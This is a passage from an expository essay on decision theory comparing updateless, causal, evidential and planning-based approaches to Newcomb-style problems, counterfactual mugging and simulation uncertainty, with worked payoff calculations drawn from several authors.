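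Erasing an agent's knowledge of its own choice can be useful, as the *five-and-ten problem* shows. An agent that knows its own program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the program looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10, I get $10", then takes whichever bill has the higher proven payoff. Suppose also that it first finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. It then takes the $5. In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Since the agent does not take the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and the agent never finds out that it has lost $5. Decision theorists call such proofs spurious.

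Under Leong's approach, the agent erases everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability *p*. Its expected payoff is:

5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*

This is highest when *p* is zero, so the agent takes the $10. It doesn't need a proof about what it will do. It also doesn't need another common remedy, acting at random now and then so that no option is ever impossible.

This works because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes. Leong also considers problems where the payoff depends on both what the agent's program answers and how long it takes to answer. In these problems, the agent must keep some knowledge of its own speed, or it cannot work out the payoff of any answer.

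### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Abram Demski replied to Leong that agents don't need to erase anything to think about acts they know they won't take. He relies on a motto from *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers questions about FDT. Soares points out that a deterministic agent will do only one thing, so every other option it considers is already impossible. Its program works out what would follow from each option and returns the best one. A worse choice would therefore contradict the program, and Soares thinks the agent's power over what happens comes from this.

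Soares illustrates the idea with an agent choosing between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain, making it do the opposite of what it normally would and need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent is told that it will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits it. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1 and the statement comes true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 anyway, and the statement is false. He concludes that nobody can trap such an agent by telling it statements of this kind about itself.

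Soares treats XOR blackmail in the same way. The agent's choice determines whether a letter comes with termites or without them, but doesn't change the odds of termites. He says that even after receiving the letter, the agent should allow that it may be in a contradictory situation that the predictor is only imagining. By refusing to pay, the agent rules out the case in which it has no termites but receives a letter and pays $1,000.

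In an example from Demski, a perfect predictor cooks dinner for an agent, choosing only dishes it predicts the agent will eat. If the predictor serves a dish the agent dislikes, the agent can infer that it will eat the dish. Demski says the agent should refuse anyway, because an agent that would refuse is never served such a dish. Similarly, an agent that sees a full box already knows it will take only that box, but it still makes sense to ask what would follow if it were the kind of agent that takes both boxes.

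He also thinks that an agent can avoid spurious proofs without erasing what it knows about itself. A programmer can add a rule that if the agent proves it will do something, it does something else. If its proofs are reliable, the agent can then never prove in advance what it will do, because it would act differently and the proof would be false. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with this rule is not misled by the spurious proof.

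Unlike Leong's test, the motto also applies when the predictor is imperfect. Soares allows that a decision may make a bad outcome very unlikely rather than impossible, and he says the argument about XOR blackmail works just as well if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Another of Gallow's examples shows why causal theorists will not accept the motto as it stands. A reliable predictor put $100 in each of two boxes if it predicted that the agent would take the left one, and $10 in each if it predicted the right one. By taking the left box, the agent makes it inconsistent for the boxes to contain only $10. Under EDT, the agent should therefore take the left box and be willing to pay up to $90 for it. Gallow says that such an agent confuses control over what it should believe with control over what the boxes contain. A friend who could see inside the boxes would have no reason to prefer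 the left one and would think paying for it a waste.

An FDT agent would also take the left box, because the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure. Defenders of the motto can reply that the friend's view leaves out how the money got there. But this is the same disagreement as in the original Newcomb problem, so someone unconvinced by one-boxing there has no new reason to change their mind.

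Leong raises a different objection, asking which acts should count as options if an agent may consider impossible ones. He finds it odd to speak of making an outcome inconsistent when it was inconsistent all along. A two-boxer never stands in front of a full box, so we can say only that its program would return "take both" if given an input describing one. Demski answers that the program determines which acts are options, since it evaluates a fixed list of outputs. Leong replies that some programs have no such list, and that an observer may want to criticize an agent for failing to consider something.

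Part of their disagreement comes from asking different questions. Leong wants an outside observer to be able to say whether an agent chose well. Demski wants to design an agent that chooses well using only what it knows, and he argues that erasure depends on an outsider who picks what to erase. He adds that "erase the right facts" could mean so many things that it barely narrows the problem. Leong admits that he has no general criterion, but says that if someone found one, consistent counterfactuals would follow immediately. His verdicts on second offers and running times support Demski's complaint, because he had to look at each problem's payoffs before he could say what the agent should keep.

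### Seeing a full box, or seeming to

Leong later became dissatisfied with deleting the statement "the agent sees a full box". A two-boxer cannot actually face a full box if the predictor is perfect, but the predictor can still work out what a two-boxer would do if it saw one. So Leong now weakens the statement to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". This leaves the same cases possible as deleting it did. He thinks the weaker statement is easier to defend as a reading of the original problem, though he regards the choice between readings as a matter of social convention.

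Leong writes here as an observer who can tell the agent from the simulation. He denies that the agent itself might be in the simulation, because a predictor may need to copy only the part of a mind that makes decisions. He compares a simulation to a forged autograph, which is still a forgery even if it matches the original atom for atom. One reader objected that there is no sharp line between an agent and a good enough simulation of it, so a decision theory can't have separate rules for each.

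An agent that might be the simulation has no knowledge to set aside, because it never knew that the real box was full. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that whenever someone simulates us to predict our actions, we should be unsure whether we are in the simulation. A simulation that could tell it was one would be no use for prediction, since it might choose differently from the real agent. Philosophers call this kind of doubt *self-locating uncertainty*. Someone can know everything about how a game works and still not know which participant they are. Treutlein says that this uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", because the agent reasons without knowing its own position.

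Even a small doubt is enough to change CDT's recommendation. Suppose the agent cares about how much money the real agent gets, and let *s* be its credence, or degree of belief, that it is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, set out what is at stake in the opaque problem. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when:

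*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

One-boxing is better whenever *s*, the probability the agent assigns to being simulated, is greater than 1/1,001. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing is better by $499,500.

The threshold in version A is almost the same. If the simulated agent causes the predictor to fill the large box, the real agent gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it would have collected if the box were empty. The gain is $999,000, so the threshold for *s* is exactly 1/1,000. The agent's credence that it is simulated will be far higher. If it expects to take only the large box when it is full, the simulated agent and the real one both see a full box, so it should think it equally likely to be either. If it expects to take both, the real agent will find the large box empty, so an agent that sees it full must be the simulation. In either case,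 it does better to take only the large box.

The same reasoning gives UDT's answers in version B. The predictor simulates an agent that sees an empty box, so an agent that sees an empty box may be the simulation and should leave the $1,000. Nobody simulates an agent that sees a full box, so an agent that sees one knows it is real and takes both boxes.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose that after tails the predictor simulates the agent being told that the coin landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" is then equally likely to be the real agent after heads or the simulated agent after tails. Paying is therefore worth $499,997.50 more than refusing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5), the same advantage UDT calculates from the prior.

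CDT and FDT agents reach these verdicts for different reasons. Cooper and colleagues explain that the CDT agent thinks it controls either the forecast or the real act, but not both. An FDT agent treats its choice as determining both.

### How likely it is that one is the simulation

In the examples above, any reasonable way of dividing credence gives the same verdict, but this is not always so. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. After heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time. The agent makes one choice after heads and two after tails, one as the simulation and one for real.

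*Halfers* say that the agent has learned nothing about the coin, so heads and tails are still equally likely. They split the credence for tails evenly between its two occasions, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. *Thirders* give equal credence to all three occasions, so the chance is 1/3. Their rule is an instance of the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), under which an agent's credence in being in a given position is proportional to the number of agents it expects to be in that position.

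Both 1/4 and 1/3 are well above 1 in 1,000, so halfers and thirders would both take one box. They can disagree if the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it runs the simulation with probability *t* and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes it right with probability (1 + *t*)/2. By the prior, one-boxing is the better policy if *t* × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, which means *t* is above 0.001. A thirder's credence is *t*/(1 + *t*) in being the simulation and 1/(1 + *t*) in being real. The denominators cancel, so a thirder who follows CDT also one-boxes when *t* is above 0.001. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is only *t*/2, so *t* has to be almost 0.002 before a halfer who follows CDT one-boxes. If the predictor's accuracy is between 50.05% and about 50.1%, the halfer takes both boxes although one-boxing is the better policy.

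Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) helps explain the thirders' success. It describes an agent that moves through a series of states, and in each one makes an observation and acts on that observation alone. The different versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging all fit this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Taylor proves that a CDT agent never has reason to depart from a policy that is best by the prior, provided it expects to follow that policy and sets its credences by SIA.

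The proof imagines a small change to a policy. After one particular observation, the agent becomes slightly more likely to do *b* and slightly less likely to do *a*. For a small enough change, the effect on the policy's expected utility is proportional to:

the sum, over every state *s* in which the agent makes that observation, of N(*s*) × (value of doing *b* in *s* − value of doing *a* in *s*)

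Here, N(*s*) is the expected number of times the agent is in state *s*. SIA sets the agent's credences in proportion to N(*s*), so a CDT agent deciding between *a* and *b* calculates the same sum, up to a constant factor. If it found that *b* was better, the small change would improve the policy, so the policy couldn't have been the best. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a similar result for problems with memory loss, such as the absent-minded driver problem.

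By Taylor's result, the best policy always passes the test, but worse policies can pass it too. This happens in Bomb if the simulated agent also sees a bomb in the Left box. An agent that expects to take Left is almost certain that it is the simulation, because a real agent of that kind sees a bomb only once in a trillion trillion games. If it is the simulation and chooses Right, the predictor will plant a bomb and the real agent will burn, so it stays with Left. An agent that expects to take Right thinks it is about as likely to be real as simulated. Choosing Left would save $100 if it is simulated but mean burning to death if it is real, so it stays with Right. CDT with SIA therefore allows both policies, while UDT picks Left unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶.

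A CDT agent can even settle on the worst policy available. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea, who must either cooperate with her twin Theodora or defect. Theodora faces the same choice twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that Theodora makes each choice as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6, Theodora then does what most of the simulations did, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite.

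That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Three policies then pass the test for a CDT agent: never cooperating (expected payoff about 2.08), cooperating with probability about 0.36 (about 1.68), and cooperating with probability about 0.88 (about 2.19). Cooperating 88% of the time is her best policy, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst. An agent that compares policies directly would choose 0.88, but a CDT agent needs a further rule to select it.

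### Predictors that do not simulate

These results assume that the predictor runs something the agent could mistake for itself, but many predictors don't. The driver who rescues Parfit's hitchhiker might judge honesty from people's faces, and another predictor might read a person's genes or reason from general facts about human psychology. A hitchhiker in the city who knows that the driver only looked at a face has no reason to suspect that the city is a simulation, and so still refuses to pay if they follow CDT.

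Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nobody simulates the agent. If a prediction always matches what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself. They extend this idea to predictors and twins that match the agent only imperfectly. For this they need a function that takes any policy the agent might have and gives the probability of each act by the predictor or twin. If this function has a derivative everywhere, they can assign the agent credences under which the policy that is best by the prior passes the test for CDT.

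The credences are hard to interpret as beliefs about where the agent is. Dorothea could equally well suppose that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one of them. She would then put the chance that she is simulated at 8/9 instead of 6/7, and the same three policies would pass the test. If Theodora in fact simulates nobody, Dorothea could not find out from any evidence which figure is right. One can avoid choosing between the figures by treating the credences as a way of calculating the best policy, but then the agent is comparing policies after all.

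The method also fails if a small change in the agent's policy can make the predictor's behaviour jump. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem of this kind in which no reasonable assignment of credences makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. They count an assignment as reasonable if it gives some credence to being each exact copy of the agent that might exist and none to being in a state that cannot arise.

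Even if the predictor runs a simulation, an agent that can tell itself apart from the simulated copy knows that it is real. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours. Each twin knows which one she is, so a CDT agent in her place sees no way to affect the other's choice, although the two choices still match. A predictor could likewise simulate an agent in version A in a room with a different carpet. The forecast is just as accurate as long as the carpet doesn't affect what the agent takes. But an agent that knows which room has which carpet can tell that it is real. An updateless agent would still take only the large box, because its policy determines what it does in both rooms.

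Some philosophers would also object to choosing a rule for credences on the grounds that it leads to good decisions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that SIA has its own justification as a rule for belief, and that arguments against it should address whether it makes sense as such a rule, not how well it works with a decision theory. By the same standard, SIA leading CDT agents to the best policy isn't evidence that it is true. A halfer who follows CDT can accept Taylor's proof and still believe that the chance of being the simulation is 1/4.

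Finally, the argument depends on what the simulated agent wants. The threshold of about 1 in 1,000 assumes that it cares about the real agent's money. Suppose instead that it cares only about what happens to itself, and that the predictor switches the simulation off once it has chosen. The agent then gains nothing from either choice if it is simulated, and gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes if it is real. A selfish CDT agent therefore takes both boxes unless it is certain that it is simulated, in which case it is indifferent.

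The agent would choose differently if it cared even slightly about the real agent. If it thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and values a dollar for the real agent more than a tenth of a cent for itself, it takes one box in the opaque problem. But an agent that cares nothing for the real one has no reason to take one box, however accurate the simulation is.

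## How far back the ignorant standpoint should lie

A CDT agent that is certain it is real can still reach UDT's verdicts if it judges its policies from a time before the predictor made its forecast and before the agent made its observations. Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about how early that time should be, and their proposals range from the moment of choice back to a time before the agent had any evidence. Counterfactual mugging is a good test of these proposals because one can move the date of the coin toss without changing the odds or the money.

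The stakes are as before: a $5 payment after heads, and $1,000,000 after tails for an agent that would have paid. At noon today, the agent hears the rules of the game and learns that the coin landed heads. What happened earlier comes in three versions:

- Recent toss: the predictor tossed the coin yesterday and made its forecast this morning.
- Old toss: someone tossed the coin a century ago, before the agent existed, and sealed the result in an envelope. The predictor made its forecast this morning.
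- Old toss and forecast: both the toss and the forecast date from a century ago.

The forecast is always right. Under a prior that gives heads a probability of 1/2, paying is the better policy by $499,997.50 in all three versions, so UDT pays in each.

### Plans and resolutions

Greene (2013) observes in *Rationality and Success* that standard decision theory privileges the present. In counterfactual mugging, paying after heads is a loss of $5 when judged from the moment of choice, however long ago the coin was tossed. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* contrasts this standpoint with that of an agent planning ahead. If the agent's basic desires stay the same and it updates by conditioning, one might expect a plan to be rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out. CDT and EDT both violate this principle in counterfactual mugging, since before the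 toss they recommend planning to pay, but after heads they recommend refusing.

One way to restore the harmony is to let the planner decide. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) examines several theories that do this, beginning with the philosopher David Gauthier's. As Greene restates it, an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included the act maximized expected utility. Greene objects that Gauthier does not specify which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem the best plan changes once the prediction has been made, and the same problem arises in counterfactual mugging. A plan made last week would be to pay, and a plan made a minute after noon would be to refuse, so if any earlier time counts, the agent should do both.

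Gauthier later narrowed his proposal so that an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan. Under this version, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay and the agent in counterfactual mugging should refuse, as they should under the rule of following the best policy only where one has already gained from it. Greene points out that the later rule works for assurances but not for threats, because someone whose threat to retaliate fails usually loses more by carrying it out.

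The philosopher Edward McClennen ties the standpoint to a resolution the agent actually made. His *resolute chooser* works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later sticks to it even if a different act then looks better. Greene describes the agent as dropping a temporal anchor when it recognizes a good plan. This answers the question Gauthier left open, but it helps only agents that learn of the problem in advance. An agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of it has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory agrees with CDT in that case.

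At noon, our agent hears the rules and the result together, so it has no anchor and refuses. If it had instead heard the rules at breakfast, before the forecast, and the result at noon, it would have resolved to pay and then paid. It doesn't matter when the coin was tossed, because at breakfast the agent wouldn't know the result of a toss from yesterday or from a century ago. But if the forecast was also made a century ago, resolving at breakfast to pay cannot affect it, so a causal planner has no reason to do so.

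A theory that needs no warning can base the choice on what the agent would have resolved to do just before the forecast. In both the recent toss and the old toss, the coin has already landed by then, but the agent doesn't yet know the result, so paying is the better plan. But this moment can also come too late. If the predictor makes its forecast only after the agent has heard the result, the agent already knows just before the forecast that the coin landed heads, and it refuses to pay.

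If the forecast was made a century ago, no agent existed then to resolve anything. Greene thinks such cases don't test an agent's rationality. He compares decision theory to a drug trial, in which the researcher varies one thing and holds constant whatever it does not affect. In Newcomb's problem, a trial that varies the act favours taking both boxes, while a trial that varies the agent's decision theory favours theories that recommend one-boxing. The second kind of trial starts when the agent can adopt a theory. A forecast made before the agent's birth comes earlier than that, so the payoff measures whatever produced the agent, which Greene calls the "agent generator".

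### The first physical form of the decision procedure

Barnett goes back to the beginning of the agent itself. In his policy-based causal decision theory, the agent draws a causal diagram of its decision problem, *D*. The diagram has the usual points, or nodes, for the act and the outcome, and also a *policy node*. The possible values of the policy node are statements such as "I am the kind of agent that takes *a* in *D*". An arrow runs from the policy to the act, and the agent is certain that the two will match. If someone has predicted the agent's choice, another route leads from the policy to the forecast. The agent then chooses the *a* with the highest value of:

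expected utility of *a* = the sum, over every outcome *o*, of P(*o* | do(policy = "take *a* in *D*")) × U(*o*)

The corresponding formula for CDT has do(act = *a*) instead of do(policy = "take *a* in *D*"). In the opaque Newcomb problem, Barnett's agent assigns the same values as an EDT agent and takes one box. But it still chews gum, because being the kind of agent that chews does not cause the dangerous gene. He believes the theory is equivalent to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's 2012 theory, in which the decision is a common cause of the act and the forecast.

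The policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin, as long as a causal chain leads from the napkin to the machine that runs the code. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. Barnett needs a limit because, in a deterministic universe, the initial state already settles what each agent will do. Without a limit, the agent would have to imagine choosing that state. Barnett excludes it because it does not implement the agent's procedure. For the same reason, the agent has no control over the programmer who wrote its code.

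The location of the node determines the verdict in Retro Blackmail, a case Barnett takes from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A researcher who has an AI agent's original source code can release a virus that will do $150 of damage to each of them unless the agent pays the researcher $100 to deactivate it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself to always refuse to pay.

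A CDT agent holds fixed the probability *p* that the researcher will release the virus. Modifying itself has an expected cost of $150*p*, compared with $100*p* for remaining as it is, so it does not modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein think that a policy-based causal agent would reason the same way, because the researcher is studying a copy that the agent can no longer affect. Barnett replies that the policy node is the original code, from which both the agent and the copy descend. If that code leads to self-modification, the researcher foresees it and never releases the virus.

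Barnett accepts that his test makes history matter. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one version, a professor wrote the complete decision procedure on a whiteboard and two students each built an agent from it. The whiteboard is then the policy node for both agents, so each should cooperate. In the other, the professor only told the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to choose the same one. Each agent's policy node is then its own student's design, which does not influence the other agent, so each should defect. An observer who saw only the finished agents could not tell the two versions apart.

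Barnett also admits that he cannot say in general where an influence on a policy stops and the policy itself begins. If a brain lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, the lesion might seem to be part of what implements their policy. They would then have to treat the cancer as under their control and avoid smoking. Barnett considers the lesion a mere influence, but calls the question of where to draw this line "worryingly arbitrary".

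He calls the period after the policy node and before the act the *pre-act post-policy time*. His rule is that when the agent compares policies, it should not condition on what it has observed about events in this period. It should treat those events as still random, with their original odds, and then do what the best policy prescribes for what it actually saw. In the recent toss, the coin landed long after the agent's procedure took physical form, so the agent gives tails a probability of 1/2 and pays.

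Barnett's rule is ambiguous when the coin was tossed a century ago. Barnett formulates the rule for *events* in the pre-act post-policy time, but also describes it as a refusal to condition on *observations* made in that time. The toss happened before that time, but the agent observes it today. The agent therefore keeps the fact that the coin landed heads and refuses to pay if the rule covers events, but sets that fact aside and pays if the rule covers observations.

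Both readings create a problem for him. On the first, an agent would pay if the coin was tossed an hour after someone first wrote down its code, but refuse if it was tossed an hour before, although it was equally ignorant of both tosses and would gain as much from being a payer in either case. On the second, the agent sets aside nearly everything it has learned, since code on a napkin has not observed anything. Its standpoint is then hard to distinguish from a prior held before any evidence, and Barnett criticizes Meacham's theory for using such a prior.

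### A prior from before any evidence

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reaches his theory through a problem with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, of sizes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that all the offers fit into two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. One more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so whatever else she does, she gains by taking the piece in front of her. By this reasoning she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by declining them all.

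Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blame Eve's ruin on her inability to bind herself, not on the theory she follows. If she could bind herself in advance, she would take a large finite number of pieces and stop. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself has more options, and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem would not excuse advice that ruins her in this one. The excuse would work if every decision theory ruined her, but a theory can recommend that she do what she would have bound herself to do.

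His *cohesive decision theory* is such a theory. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs, its desires and its options at the time. The agent ranks these strategies by:

expected utility of a strategy = the sum, over every possible world *w*, of ic(*w* : the agent follows the strategy) × U(*w*)

Here, ic stands for the agent's initial credences. Meacham leaves the colon open to either a causal or an evidential reading. What the agent has learned still affects what it does, because the strategy assigns acts to decision problems, and the agent's current beliefs are part of the problem. He also gives a version for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were. They calculate the value of each strategy under every set of initial credences they might have had, then average the results, weighted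 by how likely they now think each set is.

Meacham considers the complaint that it is unreasonable for an agent to care about its initial credences, and replies that this is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means following cohesive decision theory, an agent that does so is already being reasonable. He thinks the support for cohesive decision theory comes from its intuitively correct verdicts. This defence is weak in counterfactual mugging, because the two sides have different intuitions about the correct verdict.

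Meacham also considers what "initial" might mean. It could mean the agent's first actual credences, but he finds it arbitrary to favour them over, say, its last ones. He prefers *ur-priors*, the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence. A third possibility is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The choice matters for the old toss. Suppose the agent's designer knew the result and built it in, so the agent has always been certain of heads. If it uses its first actual credences, paying can only lose it $5, so it refuses. If it uses an ur-prior, which includes no evidence about the toss, it pays. The same choice arises for UDT, because an updateless agent whose prior already gives heads a probability of 1 also refuses.

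However, nobody has an ur-prior, a set of credences held before any evidence, to consult. Some philosophers hold that only one such set is reasonable, so every agent shares it, while others hold that reasonable agents could differ. If all agents share it, only an agent's desires distinguish its standpoint from any other agent's. Meacham sketches a global version of his theory, which selects one grand strategy covering every possible agent and requires each agent to carry out its part.

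Greene finds a more specific gap. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast at noon on July 1st, 2017. On the causal reading of Meacham's formula, binding oneself to one-boxing helps only before then. An agent judging from its ur-prior must therefore estimate the chance that it is located before that time, which seems impossible without evidence. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy only if this chance is above 0.001.

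Suppose the prior spreads the agent's location evenly over 100,000 days. If the forecast comes after 200 days, the chance that it is still in the future is 0.002, and the agent takes one box. If it comes after 50, the chance is 0.0005, and the agent takes both. Yet agents who one-box do just as well against either predictor. In counterfactual mugging, the threshold is much lower. The agent pays if it thinks the chance that the forecast is still in the future is more than 1 in 200,000, but it still needs to estimate that chance.

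If the formula is read evidentially, it doesn't matter when the predictor made the forecast, because following the strategy is evidence about the forecast either way. Greene and Barnett reject this reading because it would also imply that people shouldn't smoke in the lesion case. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the dilemma, because it evaluates what depends on the output of the agent's procedure, not what comes after a certain time.

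### Another time or less evidence

Barnett, following Greene's dissertation, objects to ur-priors altogether. He thinks someone who one-boxes is reasoning from a different time, not from less evidence. Discarding what the agent knows therefore risks losing facts that matter to the decision.

This is a good description of the opaque problem, where the agent has no observation to set aside. In counterfactual mugging, a causal agent needs both changes. The table shows how much better or worse paying is than refusing in the recent toss:

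| | Heads kept | Heads set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at noon, with the forecast fixed | −$5 | −$2.50 |
| Judged from before the forecast | −$5 | +$499,997.50 |

An agent that imagines itself before the forecast but still uses the result of the toss will refuse. So will an agent that ignores the result but treats the forecast as past. Barnett's rule has the agent both ignore the result and take a standpoint before the forecast, so he can't object to Meacham merely for leaving evidence out. He can still object that Meacham leaves out more than necessary, and that no one can say what evidence remains.

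### Greaves' Gym and the plans one may not have kept

Going back to an early standpoint is dangerous if the agent assumes that she has followed her plan ever since. In the case Barnett calls Greaves' Gym, someone who joins gains $50 if she preregistered last year and loses $50 if she did not. An agent who can't remember whether she preregistered should therefore join only if her probability of having done so is at least 1/2.

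Barnett's theory gives this answer because it counts two policies as different only if they prescribe different acts in the present problem. So the only policies are joining and not joining, and the chance that she preregistered is *p* under both. A critic might ask why the agent can't compare finer policies, such as "preregister and join". If she is certain to have acted on her policy, that policy is best, and she should join even if she is almost sure that she never preregistered.

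Barnett replies that an agent who is unsure what she did is treating that act as independent of the policy she now controls, since she could not be unsure about an act her policy covered. This reply preserves the right answer, but it makes her options depend partly on her present doubts. The standpoint is therefore less ignorant than the rule about observations suggests.

The early standpoint still has to include her doubts about her memory. Suppose people like her remember to preregister only 40% of the time. If she plans as though her memory were perfect, she expects $50, but people who join without checking lose $10 on average. If she can look for a receipt, she does better to join only if she finds one, a plan worth 0.4 × $50 = $20. An early standpoint can handle this as long as it allows for lapses and lets the policy depend on later evidence of them.

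Meacham's formula makes no such allowance, because it scores each strategy assuming the agent follows it throughout. The best strategy includes preregistering, so someone with *p* = 0.1 would have to join despite an expected loss of $40. Meacham concedes a similar problem with future acts. Under his theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go to one, even though she expects to start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober. A natural repair is to score a strategy by what would happen if the agent adopted it and sometimes slipped. The prior need not specify how often the agent slips, because a strategy can prescribe joining when *p* is at least 1/2 and staying out when it is lower.

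### Whether any cut-off is more than a stipulation

In the three versions of counterfactual mugging, the agent gets no warning of the game, and its initial credences do not include the result of the toss.

| Standpoint | Recent toss | Old toss | Old toss and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of choice | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| The agent's own resolution (McClennen) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
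| Just before the forecast | pay | pay | no agent exists yet |
| First physical form of the procedure (Barnett) | pay | pay or refuse, depending on the reading | refuse |
| Prior without evidence, causal reading (Meacham) | pay, if the forecast may still be to come | pay, if the forecast may still be to come | refuse |
| Prior without evidence, evidential reading (Meacham) | pay | pay | pay |
| UDT | pay | pay | pay |

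McClennen's cut-off is tied to a real event, but whether that event occurs depends on when the agent happens to hear the rules. A standpoint just before the forecast varies from problem to problem, and an agent facing several predictors has no single standpoint. Barnett's node is a physical object, but he chooses it based on his view of what an agent controls, and he can't say exactly where it begins.

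Meacham's reason, that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act, does not settle how far back the standpoint should lie either. On the evening before the recent toss, the agent would have bound itself to pay, but at one minute past noon today it would bind itself to refuse. Both times come before it hands over the money, and Meacham's reason gives no ground for preferring the earlier one.

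One argument favours going all the way back. With any later cut-off, such as the agent's tenth birthday, a predictor can build the game on a coin whose result the agent learned when it was nine. The agent keeps that fact, refuses, and forgoes a policy that was worth $499,997.50 before it learned the result. Only a standpoint that precedes all evidence is safe from every such game. But the loss appears only in a calculation made from before the agent learned the result, so the argument works only for someone who already gives that calculation authority over later ones.

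An agent's present beliefs supply one cut-off without any such assumption. If it first thinks about these problems today, it has good reason to commit, based on what it believes today, to a policy for every game whose toss and forecast are still to come. It would therefore pay if a coin tossed next week landed heads. Those beliefs give it no reason to honour a promise it might have made as a child, or when it was only a sketch of code, so it keeps its $5 in the game that began before noon today.

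## Facts the agent must keep: the rules, the odds and how the case arose

Wherever the ignorant standpoint lies, the agent has to know something about the game to rank its policies from there. *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified form of UDT, lists what such a ranking requires. Applied to counterfactual mugging, the list is:

- the possible worlds (heads and tails)
- the situations in which the agent must decide (a predictor asks it for $5 after heads)
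- the acts open to it in each situation (pay or refuse)
- the probability of each world (1/2)
- the outcome of each policy in each world (after tails, for example, a would-be payer gets $1,000,000 and a refuser gets nothing)
- the utility of each outcome (its value in dollars)

An agent that sets aside the result of the toss still keeps everything on this list, much as Rawls's parties keep their general knowledge of society. The predictor's accuracy and honesty are on the list too, because the outcomes depend on them. Changing a single item can reverse the verdict:

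| Change to the game | Value of paying minus value of refusing |
|---|---|
| none | +$499,997.50 |
| the prize is $4 | −$0.50 |
| the forecasts are no better than chance | −$2.50 |
| the coin can only land heads | −$5 |

In all four games, the agent might see the same thing, a coin showing heads and someone asking for $5.

### The rigged coin

Barnett considers whether a swindler could exploit agents who pay. A psychologist tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then describes the usual game to the agent and asks for $5. (Barnett's version swaps heads and tails.) Barnett replies that this is a different decision problem, in which his theory would not recommend paying. Every run now ends with a request for money, so the policy of paying is worth −$5 and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Each toss is still fair and only the stopping rule has changed, so the agent needs to know how the request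 came about as well as the odds of a single toss.

A reader of Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) offers an everyday case. A firm is selling 100 lottery tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left, and one of them is the winner. The firm calls on a man who is out, so his friend Bob buys one of the two for him. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Other readers would repay him, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 on average when Bob bought it. They would surely feel differently if Bob had bought a ticket he knew to be a loser, although the man would face the same request. Another reader notes that, unlike in Nesov's problem, nothing suggests that Bob would have handed over the prize only to someone who would have repaid him after a loss.

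Barnett's reply works for an agent that knows about the trick, but the worry was about an unwitting one. Let *r* be the probability that the agent gives to the trick before hearing how the coin landed. Paying is the better policy when:

(1 − *r*) × $499,997.50 > *r* × $5

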